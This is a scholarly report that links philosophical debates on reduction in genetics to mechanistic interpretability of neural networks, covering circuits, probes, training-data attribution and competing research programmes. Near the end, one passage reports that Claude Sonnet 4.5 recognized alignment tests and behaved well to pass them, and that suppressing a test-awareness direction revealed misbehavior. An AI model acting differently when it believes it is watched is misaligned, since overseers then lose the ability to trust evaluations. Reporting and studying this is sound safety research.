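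Waters's argument is about organisms, but researchers could take a similar approach to neural networks by explaining differences in output before trying to explain whole behaviors. They would ask why a language model answers "Paris" to one prompt and "Rome" to another that differs only in the country, rather than which circuit makes the model good at geography. Activation patching suits such questions because swapping activations between the two prompts can identify a component that makes the difference, even if many other components are necessary for either answer. The counterpart of the difference principle would be that the same swap changes the output in the same way throughout some range of prompts. Testing this requires other prompts, because repeating the swap on a single prompt gives an identical result. However, patching does not reveal the components behind what the two answers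 have in common.

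## Darden, Maull and the later Schaffner on mechanisms and partial reductions

Decades before anyone knew what DNA did, the Morgan school explained the results of breeding experiments by the movements of chromosomes, which cytologists had discovered without such experiments. Neither group had derived its results from the other's. In 1977 the philosophers Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull argued that biology often progresses through links like this between fields, and that philosophers had overlooked them because they were looking for reductions.

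### Linking two fields

Darden and Maull used *field* to mean a central problem together with the facts, techniques and explanatory goals that scientists bring to it. Cytologists, for example, stained cells and looked at them under a microscope to learn how they are built and how they divide, while breeders studied inheritance by making crosses and counting the offspring. An *interfield theory* explains how the things that two fields study are related. For instance, scientists in one field may find out where something known to the other is located, what it is made of, or what causes it.

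One of their examples is the chromosome theory of heredity, which Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed independently in 1902 and 1903. On this theory, the hereditary factors that Mendel had inferred, later called genes, are in the chromosomes. The two fields knew the following:

| Chromosomes, from microscopy | Genes, from crosses |
|---|---|
| Body cells contain matching pairs | An organism has two copies of each gene |
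| Each chromosome seems to keep its identity from one cell division to the next | A recessive allele can pass through a hybrid unchanged |
| A gamete gets one chromosome from each pair | A gamete gets one of the two copies |
| Nobody had seen whether the pairs separate independently | Mendel's pairs of alleles assort independently |
| A cell has only a few pairs | An organism has many inherited traits |

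The first three rows match, which made the theory plausible. The last two don't, and each gave one field something to look for. If genes are in chromosomes and assort independently, then at least some chromosome pairs should separate independently too. Eleanor Carothers confirmed this in 1913 in grasshoppers, where some partner chromosomes differ visibly in size, so she could see where each one went. And if there are more genes than chromosomes, some genes must be linked. By 1914 Morgan's group had found four groups of linked genes in the fruit fly, one for each pair of chromosomes.

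Bridges used the link to make a prediction about cells from an anomaly in breeding. The gene for white eyes is on the X chromosome. When a white-eyed female fly mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters should have red eyes, because they get an X from their father, and the sons should have white eyes, because their only X comes from their mother. About one fly in 2,000 is an exception. Bridges reasoned that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so a white-eyed daughter had received both, plus a Y from her father. He looked at the cells of such daughters and found two X chromosomes and a Y.

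This was a major advance, and it doesn't fit Nagel's model. Breeders learned why their ratios held by discovering that genes are parts of chromosomes, so the explanation didn't go from smaller things to larger ones. But the case doesn't show that a reduction is impossible. The premise that genes are in chromosomes also appears in the derivation of Mendel's corrected second law, and a reductionist can treat interfield theories as steps toward such derivations. Darden and Maull's argument is stronger as an account of how biologists made progress than as a claim about what could be derived in principle.

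### Mechanisms, schemas and sketches

Darden later described the connections between fields in terms of *mechanisms*. *What's behind a smile?* (Faucher, 2006) quotes the definition she published with Peter Machamer and Carl Craver in 2000. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to final ones. In protein synthesis, for example, the entities include DNA, RNA and enzymes, the activities include binding and copying, and the final condition is a finished chain of amino acids. A full description has *productive continuity*, meaning each step leads to the next without a gap.

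Biologists rarely have a full description, and two kinds of incomplete one are important here:

- A *mechanism schema* leaves out detail on purpose, so that it covers many cases. "DNA to RNA to protein" is a schema, and a biologist applies it to a particular gene by filling in the sequence and the molecules involved.
- A *mechanism sketch* has gaps because nobody yet knows what goes there. The gaps are often called *black boxes*.

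This picture of scientific knowledge differs from Nagel's. In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith follows the philosopher John Dupré in separating knowledge of how a system works from knowledge of what it will do next. Biologists understand photosynthesis in molecular detail, but they have no laws for predicting a cell's next state from the positions of its molecules, and even if they had such laws, the cell would be too complex to apply them to. Godfrey-Smith adds that the two kinds of knowledge are not fully separate, since knowing how something works includes knowing its capacities, which supports some predictions.

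Philosophers disagree about whether to call this reduction. At a 2005 symposium, William Bechtel and Steven Horst described such research in similar terms, but Bechtel thought he was describing real reductionism and Horst thought he was going beyond it. Godfrey-Smith sides with Bechtel, because most scientists would call it reductionist to explain a large thing's capacities by its smaller parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of biology have largely moved on to other questions, such as how fields combine their data and explanations.

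### How molecular detail improves a classical explanation

According to Baetu, Darden holds that classical and molecular genetics describe separate mechanisms connected in series. Mendel outlined how inheritance works. Classical geneticists filled in how alleles separate and recombine, but did not explain how genes are copied or how they affect traits. Molecular biologists then explained those two processes. This account resembles Kitcher's explanatory extension, with mechanisms in place of derivations, and it suggests that molecular biology leaves the classical explanation unchanged.

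But as Baetu's example of crossing two mutant strains showed, molecular data can correct a classical explanation. Besides opening black boxes, molecular biologists can supply details that a geneticist needs when applying the classical schema to a particular trait. Another of Baetu's examples is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease caused by a dominant allele. About 5% of the people who inherit the allele never develop the disease, and the others vary in how severely it affects them. Classical geneticists described this as incomplete *penetrance* (the share of carriers who show the trait), which gives the child of one carrier a risk of

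$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.95 = 47.5\% .$$

Molecular biologists found that the gene contains a repeated triplet of nucleotides, CAG. Normal alleles have fewer than 27 repeats, while disease alleles have 36 or more, and the number of extra repeats is related to how fast neurons decay. The disease alleles therefore form a series, though they had looked like a single allele with variable effects. A doctor who knows how many repeats a patient has can replace the average of 0.95 with a better estimate. The factor of ½ stays, because it comes from meiosis. When Baetu wrote, nobody fully understood how the extra repeats cause the disease, so the improvement did not depend on a full account of the mechanism connecting gene and trait.

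Baetu also claims that geneticists no longer need the notion of penetrance here. This goes too far, since people with the same number of repeats can fall ill many years apart. But the repeats do undermine another classical assumption, that alleles normally pass unchanged from parent to child, because a child can have more repeats than the parent.

As with the mutant strains, Baetu does not count this as a reduction. Geneticists have not translated "segregation" or "recombination" into molecular terms and have no reason to.

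### Schaffner and the Cheshire cat

Schaffner accepted the mechanistic view of reduction slowly. In a 1993 book, he compared his derivation model with a causal-mechanical one, in which scientists reduce a phenomenon by finding the lower-level mechanism responsible for it. Faucher recounts that Schaffner kept the derivation model as an ideal, partly because supporters of the other model had never analyzed what a mechanism is. By 2006, Machamer, Darden and Craver had published their analysis, and Schaffner doubted that any fully axiomatized sciences existed for the derivation model to fit.

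In his paper on the Cheshire cat problem, Schaffner argued that sweeping reductions are rare even in physics, where they depend on special requirements. He compared such reductions in biology to the cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which fades until only its smile is left. The explanations that remain are fragmentary and patchy, and he thought some of them good enough for a Nobel Prize.

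His main example comes from research on how the tiny worm *C. elegans* feeds. Some strains feed alone, and others gather in clumps. Mario de Bono, Cornelia Bargmann and their colleagues explained much of the difference:

1. In 1998 they traced it to a single amino acid in a receptor protein called NPR-1. Solitary strains have valine at that position, and social strains have phenylalanine.
2. In 2002 they killed two types of sensory neuron in social worms. These neurons detect harmful stimuli, and without them the worms fed alone.
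3. Disabling genes for channel proteins that work in these neurons had a similar effect.

Schaffner finds both reductive and nonreductive aspects in this explanation. The receptor and the channel are molecules, but the explanation also involves whole neurons, other worms and food. He analyzes it into a *preferred causal model system*, the causal model the researchers favor for the animal they studied, and the *field elements*, the wider set of findings they draw on. An explanation in this sense is about the size of one research article.

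Schaffner's later account describes molecular biology much better than his original model did, but its requirements for reduction are much weaker. Nearly any successful molecular study would count as a partial reduction, so the success of genetics no longer supports a general thesis about how two sciences are related. Schaffner seems to accept this, since he calls the general thesis a myth.

### When a mechanistic explanation is complete

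Schaffner's complaint about the word "mechanism" still has some force. The definition requires a description without gaps, but a closer look reveals a gap in almost any description. "The enzyme copies the gene" covers thousands of chemical steps, and each of those has steps of its own. If there is no stopping point, the notion of a mechanism is too loose to be used to judge when an explanation is finished.

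Rabiza (2024) reports in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that Craver requires a complete explanation to specify every causally relevant part and operation, with no placeholders. The worm explanation would fail this test, as would most explanations that biologists publish.

A more lenient answer is that explanations *bottom out* where scientists in a field consider further description unnecessary, unavailable or inappropriate. Faucher accepts that where they do so depends on the question, and points out that the answer may not lie at a lower level. Molecules help to explain why short-term and long-term memory differ, but not why old couples remember more of their life together when asked jointly, because explaining that requires looking at the couple.

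The lenient answer is more realistic, but it concedes part of the objection, because an explanation is then complete only relative to a question. Researchers have to state that question beforehand. Otherwise they can declare an explanation complete at whatever point their methods stop working. One amino acid may completely explain why two strains of worm feed differently, but the same research provides only a sketch of how a worm comes to join a group. Researchers may also fill the gaps in such a sketch wrongly. Wimsatt (2006) defends mechanistic explanation as a powerful strategy but warns that the rules of thumb behind it sometimes lead to errors.

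### Mechanisms in neural networks

Several philosophers have applied these ideas to neural networks. Most tools in explainable AI answer narrow questions, such as which pixels mattered most for one decision. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, and that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms. They recommend three activities:

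- *Decomposition* means breaking a capacity into simpler sub-functions.
- *Localization* means assigning each sub-function to a part of the system.
- *Recomposition* means building the capacity up again from the parts, to check that the account works.

Chris Olah and colleagues' main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the neurons in the network's first five convolutional layers into families by what they respond to. They then traced the connections backward and found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. Tests with artificial images showed that the curve detectors respond to curves of any color or fill, so they were not just detecting particular curved objects. One of the researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to test images much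 as the original did.

The last step is strong evidence, since a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. But the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Rabiza puts the whole network at between 5 and 6 million, so the explanation covers only about 1% of them. Kästner and Crook respond to worries about size by arguing that patterns recur within a network and that useful descriptions need not go down to single parameters. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that researchers can explain the rest of the network equally well.

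A better example of practical value is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes such mistakes easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have foreseen them through ordinary reliability testing. As with the chromosome theory, researchers learned from the internal parts what to look for in the behavior of the whole.

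Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, put more weight on experiments. They note that researchers can often train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ablating neurons is also unreliable as a test if the neurons are polysemantic. A more selective method removes the direction that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no such probe can recover the property. If the model's predictions then get worse, it was probably using that information.

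One of their case studies comes close to a gap-free mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo a prime $P$, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks learned to represent each number as a rotation, combine the two rotations, and compare the result with every possible answer $c$. Up to a constant factor, each rotation contributes to the score of $c$ the amount

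$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{P}\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $P$. The whole number $k$ sets the speed of rotation. With $P = 113$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer gets 1 and its nearest neighbors get 0.998, so a single slow rotation barely separates them. Adding up rotations with several values of $k$ widens the gap.

Millière and Buckner also describe a way to measure how well a proposed mechanism fits, which biologists generally lack. Researchers write down a simple causal model, such as "city, then state, then capital", and match each of its variables with some of the network's activations. They then swap those activations between prompts and count how often the output changes as the simple model predicts:

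$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted effect}}{\text{swaps tried}} .$$

If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted capital, the simple model is 90% accurate for those prompts. This score measures how well the model fits, but not whether the explanation is complete. A model can score 100% without specifying how the network gets from the city to the state, and a model that lists only inputs and outputs has no intermediate step to test.

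Rabiza is more cautious about how far the approach will go. By Craver's standard, a description of a neural network is incomplete because it leaves out the hardware. Rabiza accepts this and calls such descriptions mechanism sketches, though researchers omit the physical details deliberately and usually don't need them. The more serious problem is that large networks may be close to *non-decomposable*, with each part's function depending heavily on many others. Rabiza suggests that researchers may have to settle for small, local mechanisms, as neuroscientists often do. If so, interpretability would produce the kind of patchy explanations that Schaffner came to expect from biology, rather than the general account of a whole network that Kästner and Crook want.

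## The later Rosenberg on molecular explanation and natural selection

Alexander Rosenberg came to expect more of reduction over the years, unlike Schaffner, who came to expect less. In 1985 Rosenberg argued that the many-to-many relations between genes and traits are too complicated for systematic molecular explanation. He also wrote that biologists did not seem very close to explaining in molecular terms how a chick grows a wing. By the time of *Reductionism Redux* (1997), he thought this judgment was out of date, because molecular biologists had worked out much of how a fruit fly develops. In *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006), he defended reductionism for biology as a whole.

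Rosenberg's new claim is about explaining particular facts, such as why flies have segments or why some butterflies have spots on their wings. Explanations in terms of cells, organs or organisms may be true and useful, but he considers them incomplete until molecular biologists fill them in. He does not return to Nagel's model, since he still denies that biology has laws to derive.

### From egg to fly

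In 1994 the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether the egg is "computable", meaning whether one could predict how the embryo will develop from the fertilized egg's DNA sequence and the location of all its proteins and RNA. Rosenberg pointed out that the answer is trivially yes if the calculation may include anything, even vital forces. A reductionist needs a calculation that starts from molecules, calculates the cells too, and is simple enough for someone to write down.

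The fruit fly gave him reason for optimism. Its front and back ends become different in roughly these steps:

1. Before fertilization, the mother's cells make RNA from a gene called *bicoid*, and this RNA attaches to the front end of the egg.
2. After fertilization, the egg makes protein from the RNA. The protein diffuses backward, so its concentration falls with distance from the front.
3. Different concentrations switch different genes on or off. Some 25 "segmentation genes" respond, directly or through one another. They mark out broad regions of the embryo, divide these into segments, and give each segment a front and a back.
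4. The proteins from these genes switch further genes on or off, until cells are making the proteins that form particular tissues.

A simple model shows how step 3 can produce a boundary. Suppose that the concentration at distance $x$ from the front is $C_0 e^{-x/\lambda}$ and that a gene is active wherever the concentration exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The gene is then active only as far back as

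$$x^* = \lambda \ln\frac{C_0}{\theta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is a fifth of the egg's length and $C_0$ is ten times the threshold, the boundary lies 46% of the way along the egg.

Wolpert had proposed gradients of this kind in the 1960s, before anyone had found such a substance. Rosenberg compared the proposal to the joke in Molière that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The discovery of *bicoid* and its protein turned the proposal into an explanation that biologists could test.

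Rosenberg's most dramatic example is the fly gene *eyeless*. In 1995 Walter Gehring's team switched it on in tissues that normally become wings, legs or antennae, and the flies grew eyes there, with cells that responded to light. The corresponding mouse gene had the same effect in flies. Gehring estimated that building an eye takes about 2,500 of the fly's roughly 17,000 genes, and that *eyeless* directly or indirectly controls all 2,500.

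Rosenberg concluded that if switching on one gene can create an eye, the eye must be computable from molecules, at least in principle. Gehring's experiment does not establish this. It shows that *eyeless* makes the difference between an eye and no eye in those tissues, but most of the eye's construction still depends on other genes and the surrounding cells, and the experimenters did not have to know how these build it. Rosenberg replied that cells cannot remain a black box forever. The structures in the egg came from the mother, whose own cells developed through earlier molecular processes, so it would be a double standard to call the embryo computable but not its mother. Explaining cells in molecular terms is a reasonable aim for research, but the claim that this can be done is a prediction about future explanations, not a result of the experiment.

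### The argument for molecular explanation

Rosenberg gave the general argument in *Reductionism in a Historical Science* (2001) and developed it in the 2006 book:

1. A complete explanation of an event shows why it had to happen, which requires laws.
2. The only laws in biology are those of natural selection. Any others have to come from physics and chemistry.
3. Above the molecular level, an explanation by natural selection shows only how a trait could have arisen.
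4. Showing why it had to arise requires the molecular steps.

Premise 2 rests on Rosenberg's point that things with the same biological function differ too much physically to support a strict law. He added that biology also lacks laws that hold "other things being equal", because other things do not stay equal. If eyespots protect butterflies from birds, selection will favor birds that are not fooled by them, and then butterflies with some other defense. Molecular biology has the same problem. Biologists believed that all enzymes were proteins until they found RNA molecules that splice themselves.

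The exception is the principle of natural selection. *Critical notice* (Weber 2007) quotes one of the book's formulations of it. Roughly, if $x$ and $y$ are competing organisms and $x$ is fitter in their environment, $x$ will probably have more descendants in some later generation.

For premises 3 and 4, Rosenberg borrowed a distinction from William Dray, a philosopher of history. A *how-possibly* explanation removes a reason for thinking that something could not have happened. A *why-necessary* explanation shows that it had to happen. Dray thought that it always makes sense for people who have a how-possibly explanation to ask for a why-necessary one.

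Biologists explain butterfly eyespots by saying that they draw a bird's attack to a part of the wing the butterfly can do without, or that they look like an owl's eyes. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Rosenberg agreed that the explanations leave out a great deal, including which other defenses were available to the butterflies' ancestors and how success in one generation changed the next.

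Molecular biologists had begun to work out some of this. In the buckeye butterfly, a gene called *Distal-less* marks the center of each future eyespot. Killing the cells there prevents the eyespot from forming, and moving them elsewhere on the wing produces an eyespot in the new place. In 1999 Sean Carroll and colleagues found that the eyespot centers use a set of interacting genes that also separates the front of the wing from the back in fruit flies. They inferred that butterflies had evolved eyespots by reusing this older circuit.

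Watching birds attack butterflies could never have revealed this, so the case supports Rosenberg's view that molecular research can test and deepen an evolutionary explanation. It gives weaker support to the claim that only molecular research can explain why eyespots had to evolve. The shared circuit explains how eyespots became available to selection, but their spread also depended on how birds responded to them. Rosenberg said that the explanation was not yet complete.

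### Computers and cognitive limits

The later Rosenberg still accepts much of the complexity that had once made him give up on systematic reduction, but he now argues that if a description is too long for people to keep in their heads, this reflects the limits of biologists rather than a feature of biology. He named the opposite view "explanatory Protagoreanism", after the Greek philosopher who said that man is the measure of all things. He added that scientists have repeatedly overcome supposed limits on what they can know.

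Computers offer a way around this limit, because they can store and process more detail than anyone could remember. According to Weber, the 2006 book relies heavily on J. W. Bodnar's simulation of the fruit-fly embryo. Bodnar treated most of the developmental genes as switches that are on or off depending on whether the concentrations of certain proteins exceed a threshold. When the rules were run on a personal computer, they reproduced the patterns of gene activity that biologists had observed in embryos, and Bodnar could also predict some interactions between genes.

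Rosenberg also claimed that the genes literally are a program. Weber objects that the simulation shows only that one can model parts of the embryo *as if* they were switches in a computer. But Bodnar's model still addresses the old worry about memory, because it handles more interactions than a person could follow unaided, whether or not genes are literally a program.

How much computers can help depends on how complicated development is, as Rosenberg had recognized in 1997. If each of the 2,500 genes for the eye can be on or off, there are $2^{2500}$ combinations, or more than $10^{752}$. If each combination had its own effect, no computer could store the rules. Bodnar's success suggests that early development is much simpler than that, but it gives little evidence about later stages. Computing power also doesn't answer Kitcher's objection that a molecular account of inheritance would leave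 something out even for a being with unlimited memory.

### Whether explanation needs strict laws

Weber rejects the demand for strict laws. Nerve impulses in many species follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across a cell's membrane changes as charged particles flow through it. The channels that carry the particles differ in structure, but the equations correctly describe what would happen under a range of conditions. Weber thinks this is enough for the equations to explain the impulses, and would still be enough if only one species had them.

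Rosenberg answers that evolution may eventually produce exceptions to any such generalization, so it only describes how things are on Earth for a time. He thinks philosophers who call it a law are changing the meaning of "law". But he was more generous to molecular biologists, writing in *Reductionism Redux* that they do not aim at laws and are satisfied to trace one complete path from molecules to an animal. "Switching on *eyeless* produces an eye" is also a generalization about animals on Earth, and it has exceptions. If it can contribute to an explanation because physics and chemistry underlie it, so can the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Requiring strict laws is therefore no reason to prefer molecular explanations over others unless someone derives the molecular ones from chemistry, which nobody has done for a fly's eye.

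### Natural selection as a law of physics

Reductionists who rely on natural selection face a difficulty. Selection favors wings that work, whatever they are made of, so the principle of natural selection seems to be about function, not structure. Antireductionists such as Elliott Sober cite it as a higher-level principle that covers physically very different things. In 2001 Rosenberg admitted that if this principle could not be reduced, none of biology could be.

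Rosenberg's solution in 2006 was to make the principle of natural selection a basic law of physics or chemistry, which applies first to molecules. For example, two kinds of molecule might copy themselves and sometimes break down. While building blocks are plentiful, the number of molecules of a kind with copying rate $b$ and breakdown rate $d$ grows in proportion to $e^{(b-d)t}$, where $t$ is time. If the rates per hour are 0.10 and 0.02 for kind A, and 0.15 and 0.09 for kind B, then B copies itself faster but A lasts longer. Starting from equal numbers, A will be about 7.4 times as common as B after 100 hours. A is "fitter" in a sense that can be defined without reference to organisms.

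Ordinary chemistry seems to explain this outcome, so it is unclear why selection has to be an additional law. According to Weber, Rosenberg replied that infinitely many combinations of stability, copying rate and environment can make one molecule more common than others, and that only the principle of natural selection covers them all. Weber observes that this sounds like what antireductionists say. It also closely resembles Kitcher's argument that pairing and separation explain Mendel's law because they can occur in so many physical forms. Rosenberg had answered Kitcher that all the molecular forms of meiosis share the property of having been selected for pairing and separating chromosomes. But that property is defined in the cytologist's terms, so the answer concedes most of Kitcher's point.

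Rosenberg also held that the principle of natural selection for organisms should be derivable, level by level, from the one for molecules. Weber asks whether this brings back the derivational reduction that Rosenberg had rejected.

### Higher-level terms in molecular explanations

Molecular biologists still talk about wings, eyes and genes, and many genes are named for what happens to the animal when they fail. A fly without a working *wingless* gene, for example, has no wings. Rosenberg doesn't propose to get rid of such terms. He thinks that the study of whole organisms identifies the patterns that need explaining, and that molecular biology explains them.

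This division of labor is not strict, because functional terms also appear in the explanations. Calling the *bicoid* protein a signal, for example, describes what it does in the embryo. Rosenberg would answer that one can analyze each such role into chemical capacities, such as binding to a certain stretch of DNA.

Rosenberg also argued against explanations that run downward, from cells to molecules, such as Kitcher's explanation of the abnormal limb. He discussed a similar case, in which a segment of the embryo blocks a diffusing molecule. The segment consists of molecules, which do the blocking. If the segment has a separate power to block, it is something more than its molecules, which both sides deny. If it has no such power, the molecular explanation is more fundamental. Antireductionists could avoid this conclusion only by making causation depend on what people find explanatory, which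 Rosenberg considered unacceptable.

The argument is persuasive about causes. But even if the segment and its molecules are the same thing under two descriptions, the longer description may not always explain better.

### Explaining a network by its training

Rosenberg's complaint about just-so stories has a counterpart in machine learning. In 2023 Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, criticized researchers who examine only the finished model. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, argues that they often tell a pleasing story about what a component is for without asking how it arose. A component may have been useful early in training and then lost its use, as the human tailbone did during evolution. Saphra does not mention Rosenberg, but both start from the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes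 sense except in the light of evolution. She made the same case in Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works".

Training resembles natural selection only in part. It repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, rather than breeding from a population of competing networks. But like natural selection, it favors what works, however the network does it. One can therefore explain a component by saying that it reduced the loss, just as one explains an eyespot by saying that it saved butterflies from birds, though the explanation may be just as speculative.

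Saphra's remedy is to repeat an analysis on *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. In one of her own projects, text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that handled new data differently. Some models might just have been slower and would have joined the better cluster later. The checkpoints showed that some did move, but that models near the center of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on. Saphra notes that some simple claims need no training history, and that causal claims require experiments as well as observation.

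In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) make the biological analogy explicit. They analyzed four versions of a two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer from earlier research, each with a different random starting point, and compared checkpoints between steps 900 and 49,900. For many tokens in context, they estimated how strongly each of the 16 attention heads supported or opposed the prediction, then plotted the tokens so that those with similar patterns lay close together. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase gradually separated from the rest as the induction heads formed. The plots also revealed a previously unnoticed cluster of spaces and line breaks. All four versions gave similar results. The plots show when these structures appear but not what in the training data causes them.

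Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the causes by changing the data. They used four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and concentrated on the period of training in which induction heads form. For each training sample $z$, they estimated its influence on a head as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f .$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head performs its function, and the gradients $\nabla$ show how each would change with the head's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A positive value means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head.

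The formula gives only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues retrained the models. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless text. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples with positive influence accounted for up to half of the total.

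The same changes in data also affected how well the models used earlier text to improve their predictions. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads cause this ability in models with neurons, and Chen and colleagues present their result as causal evidence. Their result is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished models, but repetitive data could improve both the heads and the ability without one causing the other. Chen and colleagues also did not retrain any model with billions of parameters.

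This experiment goes well beyond a just-so story, and biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the eyespot in the same way. But the models ended up with similar induction scores whether Chen and colleagues removed the influential samples or repeated them. The scores rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. Individual samples therefore help to explain when the heads formed, but the heads seem to have formed because repetition is common throughout the data and copying helps to predict it. This explanation is more like Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio than a record of every birth. It counts against Rosenberg's view that the detailed history is always what completes the explanation, although the researchers had to intervene on the details to find this out.

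## What interpretability researchers claim, and how networks differ from organisms

Philosophers took up the reduction of genetics after molecular biology had succeeded, and they argued about how to describe that success. Interpretability researchers disagree about the more basic question of whether explaining whole networks by their parts is a sensible aim. They do not defend their positions by appeal to Mendelian genetics, so the comparisons below with Schaffner, Kitcher, Waters and others are this report's own.

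### Reverse engineering from the parts

The most ambitious aim is to work out everything a network does from its components. In a 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, Chris Olah compares this to reverse engineering a computer program from its compiled file. The weights correspond to the compiled file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly describes the goal as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms".

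*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind this work: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behavior, and that a sparse subset of the network carries out the algorithm. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit satisfies both, but it comes from a small model they trained to be sparse.

Reverse engineers are most like Schaffner in the 1960s, since they too promise a complete account based on early successes. But Schaffner wanted to derive an established theory of inheritance from chemistry, whereas reverse engineers start with a network's weights and hope to arrive at a higher-level description that nobody has yet.

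Interpretability researchers also disagree about what the parts of a network are. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit, and these different uses reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Morgan's students did not know what genes were made of, but they could identify the *purple* gene by crossing flies.

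### Starting from representations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that reverse engineering is the wrong approach because neural networks are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of parts. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule of air.

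They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp is unlikely to capture an advanced model's behavior. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a text that short could capture the behavior, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model to do the same job. A summary that leaves out rare cases is also of limited use for safety, because the risks often lie in those cases.

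Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results:

- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset.
- A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

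They instead recommend *representation engineering*, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress that pattern. In support, they note that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that organization matters more than individual components.

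The argument about length shows at most that no short text can capture everything a model does. A single behavior may still have a short explanation, as string closing does. Much of a large model's size probably goes into storing facts, and it may be possible to explain how the model retrieves them without listing them all. The argument would also count against representation engineering, since "this direction represents honesty" is a short description that will miss rare cases too. The layer-removal results are also weak evidence, because a part can matter even if a backup compensates when it is removed, as with redundant genes. The track record is more worrying, though it concerns particular methods and could improve.

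The closest position in genetics to Hendrycks and Hiscott's is Kitcher's preference for explanations in terms of chromosomes rather than molecules. But Kitcher thought a molecular account would leave something out even for a being with unlimited memory, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott, like the early Rosenberg, mostly argue that there is too much detail for people to grasp. Kitcher could also point to meiosis as a higher-level explanation that already worked. Representation engineers can often change a model's behavior, but they have no comparable explanation of it.

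### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind drew a more moderate conclusion from similar disappointments. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team no longer pursues complete reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress by *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that should track the real goal. Rob Wiblin's introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda describes a similarly modest hope of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

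The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

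The team had also predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model can recall facts about a given person or place. The team still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several", as long as researchers judge it by its results on tasks.

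One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. The Morgan school is another good example, since nobody had a practical use for the distance between the genes *purple* and *vestigial*. But Morgan's students also had constant feedback, because they could use each map to predict how many flies of each kind the next cross should produce. The pragmatic approach leaves room for this kind of work, since a falsifiable prediction can serve as a proxy task when the aim is understanding.

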